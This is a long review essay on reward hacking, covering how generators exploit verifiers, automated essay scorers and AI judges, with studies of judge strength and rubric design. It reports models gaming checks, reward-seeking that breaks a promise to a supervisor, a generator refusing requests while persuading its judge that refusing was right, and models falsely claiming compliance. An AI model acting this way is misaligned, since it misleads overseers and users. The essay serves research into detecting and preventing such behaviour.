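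Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, link gaming the verifier to how models are trained. They asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east." GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes listed each train's direction instead. Those answers passed because the program checked only whether the directions were right. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which didn't have that training, never took the shortcut. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the training may not be the only cause.

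### How far better checks can go

Defenders of checkable rewards can reply that these checks were incomplete and that developers can extend them. The memorized compiler, for example, would fail a test on new programs. Developers can also look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many strange inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. A faulty checker might, for instance, treat text printed by a program as proof that the program works.

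Consistency makes programs attractive as checkers, but it also makes finding every loophole important, because a faulty program is wrong in the same way every time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of what happens when a checker accepts bad answers. In one, training is robust to these errors, even with noise of up to 20%, while in the other, training amplifies them. Part of the disagreement may come from the type of error. A generator can learn to exploit a consistent mistake but not random ones, and some of the evidence for amplification comes from systematic errors.

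A developer may not notice, either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run can fail to show whether the accepted answers were correct, because it contains only the checker's verdicts. The paper proposes auditing some of the responses independently and using the results to correct the training, which worked in small simulated problems. But an independent audit of an essay requires someone to read it and use the judgment that the check was supposed to replace.

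Yoon and colleagues tried to protect response quality without a judge. They reasoned that a good answer should look plausible as a reply to the request alone, and that this could be measured by how predictable the text was to the untrained model. Their first version gave a bonus for predictability. The model they tested it on learned to repeat itself, and its responses became more than three times as long. Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, worse than the 2.16 it reached without the bonus.

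Their second version, CALIF, sets a lower and an upper limit on how predictable a response should be. The limits come from the predictability of two answers the untrained model gives to each request, one with the constraint and one without it. A new response that meets at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its predictability falls between the limits. Below the lower limit it keeps only its constraint reward, and above the upper limit it gets nothing. This kept average quality at 4.6, slightly above where it started, while raising the share of constraints met from 27% to 35%. The 8-point gain is less than half of the gain from rewarding constraints alone.

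Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they added a model of human preferences to their reward. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30, not far above its starting score of 25.5. Some of the original IFBench gain may have depended on not answering the question properly.

The reply is therefore strongest for software, where developers can turn each exploit they find into another test. It is weaker for writing. A program can confirm that an essay has a paragraph beginning "Critics argue," and a developer could add checks that the paragraph is at least 80 words long and names a critic. An essay could pass all three without answering the criticism.

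## The case that checkable criteria stop measuring quality

The mastery view's objection to checkable criteria is that AI models soon learn to meet them, after which the criteria no longer separate better work from worse. A program can count the misspelled words in an essay correctly every time, but the count may have little to do with how good the essay is.

In student essays, simple counts can predict a human rater's scores about as well as a second human rater does. ETS, which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, has a scoring program called e-rater that measures features such as grammar errors, the length of an essay's sections and the rarity of its words. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that best reproduce human scores on past essays. For essays arguing a position, ETS found a correlation of 0.79 between e-rater and a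 human rater, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. For essays analyzing someone else's argument, the correlation was 0.76 between e-rater and a human rater and 0.79 between two human raters.

These features are mostly stand-ins for the qualities that readers care about. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares them to a large home library. The owner is probably well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot. Similarly, a writer can learn rare words without reasoning any better.

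### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS tested this early on with e-rater, its automated essay scorer. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts in writing, linguistics and computing to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high. According to NCTE (2013), the American association of English teachers, human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. Two markers choosing at random from six scores, each equally likely, would do so on 44%.

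Some of the essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from readers repeated whole paragraphs. Others reused key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analyzing it. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic essays.

Small changes to an ordinary essay have less effect. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014), Bejar, Flor and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same.

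That year, Perelman and three undergraduates also created the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense. One essay includes the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website, and all scored between 4 and 6 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman had made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones.

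ETS researchers then repeated the test on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater, and most got a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater gave scores that were somewhat lower but still much too high.

Cahill and colleagues also compared the BABEL essays with real ones that had similar e-rater scores. They used a statistic that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. These are the ranges across five exam tasks:

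| Feature | Difference between BABEL and real essays |
|---|---|
| Rarity of words | 1.00 on every task |
| Average word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Number of sections (e-rater's "organization") | 0.39–0.77 |
| Length of sections (e-rater's "development") | 0.26–0.77 |
| Spelling, punctuation and capitalization | 0.21–0.37 |

The first row means that practically every BABEL essay used rarer words than practically every real one. Vocabulary that extreme should have been a warning sign, but e-rater added it to the score. Human raters seem to apply conditional rules instead of adding up weighted features, as Ramineni and Williamson (2018) concluded in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. For example, a reader who finds no argument in an essay can give it a 1, however impressive its vocabulary.

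Cahill and colleagues used e-rater's own features to build a detector, which flagged every BABEL essay in their test and no real ones. When they ran it on about 435,000 other exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given nearly all of those a 1 or marked them as unscorable. Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still pad their essays and memorize rare words, and Perelman doubts the detector would catch those who do.

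That seems right about students, but the detector also complicates the case against checkable features. The features contained enough information to identify the nonsense, but e-rater's way of adding them up didn't use it.

### Memorized text in real exams

Students bring some memorized text, called "shell" language, into the exam. It fits almost any topic, such as a sentence saying that the issue is complex and that the following paragraphs will examine both sides. Shell language adds length and correct grammar but no argument.

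Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a program to detect shell language, tried it on more than 200,000 GRE essays, and then had a selection of essays rescored. The new scores were lower overall, but the team found no evidence that shell language had affected the official scores. Because human raters take part in official GRE scoring, this result doesn't show that e-rater alone would have been unaffected.

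ETS found that e-rater scored essays by test takers from mainland China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and its researchers suspected memorized text. *Flawed algorithms are grading millions of students’ essays*, a news report on the study by Ramineni and Williamson, attributes the higher scores to the essays' above-average length and sophisticated word choice, which outweighed their below-average grammar and mechanics.

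BABEL essays got much of their advantage from length and vocabulary too. Both are easy for a program to measure, but e-rater uses them as stand-ins for qualities that are harder to measure. For example, it uses the length of an essay's sections to judge how well the essay develops its ideas. These cases are good evidence that a checkable stand-in becomes less reliable when writers aim for it. They are much weaker evidence about correct spelling, which readers value for its own sake.

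Even the grammar scores depend on which errors a program can find. Perelman points out that e-rater missed glaring article and preposition mistakes in the BABEL essays. In studies Perelman cites, the classroom version of e-rater found only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors. A writer aiming for a perfect grammar score from that program could leave most of those errors in.

Some old tricks don't work on newer scorers. Walsh and Ivan (2026) found in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that a scorer based on a language model was generally robust to padding and sophisticated wording. Duplicating text, which worked well on e-rater in 2001, lowered the score.

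### GRE essays by ten AI models

Language models can get inflated scores simply because they write clean prose, without the deliberate effort made by the people who fooled e-rater. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. Each wrote 200 essays, half on whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences and half on whether studying a society requires studying its cities. The models saw only the exam question and a request for about 500 words. GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored all 2,000 from 0 to 6, and so did e-rater.

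E-rater gave every model a higher average than the raters did. GPT-4o averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the raters. For most models the gap was between 0.5 and 0.8 points, but for Llama, an early model that often wrote badly, it was 2.2 points.

E-rater's scores for GPT-4 are a clear case of saturation. It gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while trained raters gave 48% of them a 5 and 49.5% a 4. E-rater's scores were therefore almost useless for picking out GPT-4's better essays, even though the trained raters saw a difference.

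This table gives the feature scores. Mechanics covers errors in punctuation, capitalization and similar matters, and a value closer to zero means fewer errors. Development is the logarithm of the average length of an essay's sections, and word length is in letters.

| Writer | Human score | e-rater score | Mechanics | Development | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | −0.048 | 3.82 | 6.10 |
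| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | −0.050 | 3.79 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | −0.022 | 3.76 | 5.61 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | −0.010 | 3.77 | 5.15 |
| Llama | 1.82 | 4.04 | −0.036 | 4.43 | 4.65 |
| Students (2021) | Not given | Not given | −0.103 | 4.29 | 5.11 |

All ten models made fewer mechanical errors than the students, but among the models, fewer errors no longer went with better essays. Koala had the best mechanics score and one of the lowest human scores, while Gemini and GPT-4o had the two worst mechanics scores and the two highest human scores. The differences in mechanics are tiny and may come from harmless punctuation that e-rater counts as an error. One would expect this of a saturated criterion, because once nearly all the real errors are gone, the remaining variation is mostly noise.

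The "development" feature measures only how long the sections are, but Zhong and colleagues take the students' high score as a sign of strong structure and coherence. Converted back from logarithms, the scores are about 73 words per section for students and 44 for GPT-4o. Llama has the highest development score, although the raters judged it by far the worst writer. So the feature didn't measure the development of ideas very well, even though no one was trying to exploit it.

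E-rater's ranking of the ten models counts against the mastery view, because it matched the human raters' ranking except that the top two were swapped. E-rater's scores were too high and too close together, but they still predicted which models wrote better. Word length may be part of the reason. Gemini used the longest words and Llama the shortest, and the order in between was fairly close to the raters'. Because the models still differed in word length, this very crude feature could still give some information about quality. The BABEL essays suggest that this would probably change if a developer rewarded long words.

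Zhong and colleagues explain the gap between e-rater and the raters by saying that AI essays combine nearly perfect language with shallow meaning. That is plausible, but the raters gave only one overall score per essay, so the study doesn't show whether they found the essays shallow. The study also covers only two questions and models that are now at least two years old. Newer models are unlikely to make more spelling mistakes, though, so AI essays probably still score near the maximum on conventions.

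ETS has since taken a similar position on its own program. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, says that e-rater learned its weights from human essays, in which good language and good reasoning usually go together, and that applying those weights to AI essays inflates their scores. Hao doesn't consider e-rater flawed, but recommends that future systems put more emphasis on evidence, reasoning and depth, which are the hardest features to check.

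Some scorers built on simple features don't overrate AI writing. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of scorer on human essays and ran them on 15,437 human essays and 3,023 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scorers that used measured features rated the human essays considerably higher, while those built on language models rated the GPT essays 10–15% higher, perhaps because these essays resembled the text the models had learned from. They didn't compare the GPT essays' scores with human ratings, so it isn't clear which scorers were more accurate. But inflated scores for AI writing evidently don't come only from counting errors.

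### Sixteen criteria for Korean essays

E-rater reports measured features, which aren't quite the same as rubric criteria scored by people. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows saturation in a human-scored rubric. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. Students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. The models were instructed to write at an elementary, middle or high school level.

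The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a lead of 18.35. Spelling and register, meaning a level of formality that suits the genre, supplied 8.19 points of it, or 44.7%. All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were at the maximum, as were 70 of the 72 ratings of their register. These are some of the criteria, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Criterion (maximum) | Students | Models | Models' lead |
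|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Depth of evidence (5) | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Fit with the assigned topic (5) | 3.67 | 4.97 | +1.31 |
| Creative wording or style (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
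| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling accounts for more of the score gap between students and models than any other criterion, but it doesn't distinguish the models from one another. GPT-4o's overall score averaged 6.4 points higher than Solar's, and none of that difference came from spelling.

The rubric made a perfect spelling score easy to get. An essay earned all 10 points if it had fewer than one error per 100 words, so a 500-word essay with four mistakes scored the same as one with none. A stricter scale might have separated the models a little, but the difference between four errors and none probably has little to do with how good an essay's argument is.

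Students had the highest average of the five groups on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2 for the highest on creative wording. This fits the mastery view, since no rule could settle these scores and the models were perfect on the criteria where one could. But the three readers hardly agreed on these three criteria. The reliability of their average score, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The margin of error for each of the three criteria includes zero. On phrasing, one reader scored every model above the students, while another scored every model below them.

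Saturated criteria are hard to replace with ones that still separate good texts from bad. Creativity scores still vary, but three readers with the same training couldn't agree on who was creative. Some of that variation is just disagreement between readers, and a generator can't learn to be more creative from it.

The study also gives less support to the idea that the models won on surface features alone. Without spelling and register, they would still lead by about 10 points. They had a clear lead on depth of evidence, which is not a surface feature, and they hadn't reached the maximum score there. Their lead doesn't depend on the large number of points for spelling, since it grows to about 21 points when all 16 criteria have equal weight.

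Some criteria that require judgment also saturated. The models averaged 4.97 out of 5 on fit with the assigned topic, which takes some judgment to assess. Register does too, because the rubric gave readers no rule beyond "appropriate" or "inappropriate." A model can master a subjective criterion if competent readers mostly agree on what satisfies it, so the criteria that models master are not always checkable, although spelling is.

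Park and Han's study included only six student essays, two per school level, so its figures don't describe students in general. The models led by 24.75 points at elementary level but 8.63 at high school level, so part of the overall lead comes from comparing language models with young children. The readers also knew that the essays came from both students and AI. They had helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were AI-written, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. A reader who suspected AI may have been more reluctant to call an essay creative. The models weren't writing for this rubric, so the study shows saturation in ordinary AI writing but not what training on the rubric would do.

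### Keeping a saturated criterion as a minimum

A defender of checkable criteria can accept most of this evidence and still reply that a saturated criterion has achieved its purpose. The rubric required correct spelling, and every essay now has it, so the criterion can remain as a safeguard against new mistakes. Human examiners already treat conventions in roughly this way. The GRE's scoring guide allows minor errors even in an essay that earns a 6, and errors that interfere with meaning appear only in its descriptions of the lower scores.

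For conventions, treating the criterion as a minimum is a good reply. Readers want correct spelling, and a generator can pass an accurate checker only by spelling correctly. But a minimum only identifies unacceptable essays, so defending the score this way means no longer claiming that it measures quality.

Treating a criterion as a minimum also means keeping it out of the total. Suppose that 60% of a rubric's points are for criteria that every current model meets. A model that earns only half of the remaining points still scores 80%, so developers who look only at the total could easily mistake a mediocre writer for a good one. A model that earns three quarters of the remaining points scores 90%. The two models differ by 10 percentage points on the full rubric but by 25 on the criteria that still separate them.

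Harder checks could restore some of the variation. When models can meet a limit of 500 words, a developer can add a limit for each paragraph. A spelling check can't be made stricter in the same way, because no essay can have fewer than zero errors. A harder check on form also doesn't necessarily make the score a better measure of quality. The models trained on difficult formatting constraints, for example, stopped answering the question.

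The reply doesn't work for stand-ins for quality like length and rare vocabulary. A minimum section length would have passed Llama's bad essays before GPT-4o's good ones, and a minimum number of rare words would encourage prose like BABEL's. Readers at least want correct spelling, but adding long words to meet a standard may make an essay worse.

Because the program inflated the scores of essays from mainland China, ETS decided to use e-rater's overall score only to check the human rater's. If the two scores were within half a point, the human score stood. If they were further apart, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Under this rule, a nonsense essay that got a 5 from e-rater and a 1 from a human would go to a second person, and the 5 would not count. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score, so e-rater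 still saved a good deal of reading.

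## The case that the judge decides which criteria hold

ETS treated e-rater's inflated scores as a marking problem and relied more on human readers. According to the judge view, AI judges have the same problem. A criterion stops tracking quality when the judge applying it makes mistakes that a generator can exploit. Even a subjective criterion like depth should therefore hold if the judge is strong and independent of the generator.

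*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the idea in a formula:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the text, $B$ is the judge's bias (toward long answers, for example) and $\epsilon$ is random error. A generator can exploit a consistent bias but not random error, so training can raise $J$ by raising $B$ alone. If $B$ is close to zero, the generator can raise its score only by writing better.

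This argument also applies to subjective criteria, as long as readers agree enough for $r_{\text{true}}$ to be meaningful. It fits the essay-editing experiment too, in which GPT-3.5's overall scores drifted from the human readers' scores when it judged inside the revision loop but not outside it.

AI judges differ in skill. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports a comparison of 18 judges on difficult rubric criteria. Their accuracy, averaged over passes and fails, ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, generators learned to exploit six within 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still changed the trained model.

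### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

The reference judges were three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes mostly favored the generator. In science it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

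A rising score can come from better answers, from exploited mistakes or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had only just started to credit. Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions. A new credit is a criterion that the judge marks as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and it counts as wrong if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, weighted by the importance of each criterion:

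$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums cover every criterion $k$ of every test question. $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. Here is a made-up example with a single essay:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, 25 steps ago | Training judge, now | Panel judges who accept it |
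|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 3 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Answers an objection | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Gives a concrete example | 2 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Connects the example to the position | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The exploitation rate excludes the first criterion because it isn't a new credit. The other three have a total weight of 6. The panel unanimously rejects only the criterion about the objection, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/6, or 50%. If rejection by two of the three panel members were enough, the rate would be 4/6, or 67%. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the reported rates conservative.

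| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates because they cover only new credits, not all criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria before training, but such mistakes can still be a large share of the few credits that change in 25 steps.

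Training with the weak judge improved the model's answers at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 before slipping to 0.36, while the weak judge's own score was highest near the end. Once the model stops improving, fewer new credits are correct, so the exploitation rate can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. Some of the strong judge's 15–28% rate is probably noise, since a borderline criterion can change from "not met" to "met" without the model having learned anything.

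Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test that uses rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its own.

*Rubric Dropout* also used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge and found an even wider gap. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected no more than 3.1% of criteria, so nearly all of its errors were undeserved credit. Training should produce this pattern, because a generator gains nothing from answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

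This is good evidence that a better judge reduces drift, even though the strong judge didn't stop the medical answers from getting worse overall. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and their two judges differ in more than accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and GPT-4o-mini isn't.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four training runs in which the judge wrongly credited a criterion, and used AI models to describe and sort the mistakes. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the answer implied what the judge credited but never said it. In the remaining 29%, the answer addressed the criterion's topic but did not make its specific claim.

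The wording of a criterion can invite any of these mistakes. Suppose an essay argues that schools should ban phones, and the rubric has a criterion about answering an objection:

| Wording | Text that might get undeserved credit | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Raises a serious objection and refutes it" | "Parents may need to reach their children in an emergency." (The essay then changes the subject.) | The judge credits one part of two |
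| "Shows why some readers would disagree" | "A ban would not be easy for every family." | The judge fills in an objection that the essay never states |
| "Addresses parents' concerns about a ban" | "Parents have argued about phones in schools for years." | The judge matches the topic |

A safer version would use two criteria: "States a specific reason against the ban" and "Gives a reason why that objection does not defeat the case for a ban." Each has only one part, the first requires an explicit statement, and the second ties the reply to the objection. This wording leaves less room for error, but the second criterion still isn't checkable because the judge has to decide whether the reply is any good.

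Clearer instructions to the judge may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues had already told their judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same mix. Using a stronger judge therefore leaves fewer mistakes for a generator to find, but of the same kinds.

Factual content also carried most of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, at about 71%, compared with only 11% for style and communication. One criterion required the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge could easily give credit to an answer that says only that blood volume changes during pregnancy, even though the criterion looks checkable. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report exploitation rates for each type of criterion, but style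 alone is unlikely to account for rates as high as 65%.

Even a word limit can fail as a criterion if the judge doesn't count the words. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained on the scores of a small AI judge. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72% to 63%. Meanwhile, the number of responses in which it explicitly claimed to meet the requirements rose from one to 56, out of 541.

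The checkability view can explain that result equally well, because a program that counts words is an ideal judge of a word limit. The two views differ on criteria that no program can check, which the judge view predicts will hold up if the reader applying them is good enough.

### Judges that resemble the generator

A judge that is the same model as the generator may be easy to fool even when it is fairly accurate. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges. They measured each judge's agreement with stronger models by F1, which is 1 when the judge gives credit exactly where the stronger models do. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 on difficult medical questions. Gemma was one of the best judges to train with, but Qwen3 8B got worse when it was trained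 with itself as the judge.

They also found that the judge with the highest agreement often wasn't the best to train with, and that cheap judges could do as well as expensive ones. A very weak judge could do harm, but above some level of accuracy, independence may matter more than further gains in accuracy. This conclusion is tentative because the comparison of Gemma with Qwen3 covers only one pair of judges, and Plesner and colleagues didn't test for exploited biases.

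Using a judge from a different company may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges favor answers from their own model family in all four families it tested, which is a reason to mix judges from different families. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that answers that fooled one family's judge also fooled another's. In that study, Gemma-3-12B was trained on math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. In three of five runs, training raised the share of answers it accepted by 16 to 21 percentage points but did not raise the share that were correct.

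Qwen3-4B, a judge from another model family, accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training and 62–64% after it in the two runs tested. When it had to solve each problem before seeing the answer, it accepted one or two of 196 wrong answers. Having its own solution to compare with the answer helped more than coming from another model family. Essays have no single solution, but a judge could perhaps list the strongest objections to a position before reading how the essay deals with them.

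### Mistakes that the reference judges share

One objection to this evidence is that the reference judges are AI models too. If they miss the same flaws as the training judge, their scores will rise with its scores and hide the drift.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, they provide about as much information as

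$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, around 50 in total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors were more common among the most accurate models, even those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two different types of AI judge.

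This is more of a problem for Mahmoud and colleagues because their panel must be unanimous. If even one of the three panel judges makes the same mistake as the training judge, the exploitation rate doesn't count it. A training judge that tends to make the same mistakes as a panel judge will therefore look better than it is, and GPT-OSS-120B may well resemble the panel judges more than GPT-4o-mini does.

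Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria each in medicine and science. They used macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel judges scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By the experts' standard, the strong training judge was about as good as the panel, so some of the credits it was counted as giving wrongly may have been the panel's mistakes. The answers came from GPT-4 models that hadn't trained against these judges, so the comparison doesn't show whether the panel remains accurate once a generator has learned to exploit a judge.

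Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained generators on the smaller judges' scores. The generators exploited all the small judges that gave a score without reasoning first, and making these judges larger only delayed the exploitation.

Liu and colleagues trained generators against small judges that had learned GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The generator with the highest scores learned to refuse the user's request and convince the judge that refusing was correct. The reference score kept rising along with the small judges' scores, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. On a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same generator beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

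GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge whose exploitation rate stayed flat in the medical and science runs. Those runs lasted about 475 steps, while Liu and colleagues' generators needed roughly 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the setups differ and Liu and colleagues' judges gave one overall score instead of marking criteria, but a judge that holds up in a short run may fail in a longer one. The reference judges should include people, because anyone who asked for an essay would notice a refusal immediately.

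### Generators that learn what graders like

A stronger generator may also work out what its grader rewards. In one example from the training of OpenAI's o3, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader would reward an even one, and it decided to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

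The researchers solved this by training two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs, using thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies tend to use the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over that of OpenAI's leaders.

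They applied this to four versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often on average. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task:

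| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The original gpt-oss-120b used a coding style 33 percentage points more often when it believed the grader preferred that style than when it believed the grader preferred the alternative. In a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the difference was 86 points.

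The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short coding tasks, so it isn't clear how much reward-seeking affects essays. Reward-seeking also isn't necessarily a problem for the judge view. It can lead a generator to write real answers to objections if the generator predicts that the judge rewards them and the judge can recognize them. But a generator that reasons about its grader could search deliberately for the judge's remaining mistakes instead of finding them by trial and error, so a judge that is good enough for today's generator might not be good enough for the next one.

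Mahmoud and colleagues found no sign of this among small models. When they repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter model. But all three are much less capable than o3 and may not have been able to reason about their grader in the same way.

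## The case that the rubric's structure decides

According to the rubric-structure view, better judges don't solve the problem because even a perfect judge scores only what the rubric asks for. A generator can neglect any quality that the rubric leaves out, and it can make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting several easy ones. It can do both whether a program or a careful reader decides if each criterion is met.

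### Better by the rubric, worse overall

The best evidence for this view is Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, in which the answers got worse despite little drift.

The three reference judges compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once using each question's rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Judge error doesn't easily explain this reversal, since the same judges read the same answers both times.

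The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric (changes calculated before rounding):

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

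Only completeness improved. The answers became nearly three times as long and made more factual claims. As the model met more of the rubric, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The correctness scale counts errors, so a longer answer loses points even if it is just as accurate sentence by sentence. That seems reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim could do harm.

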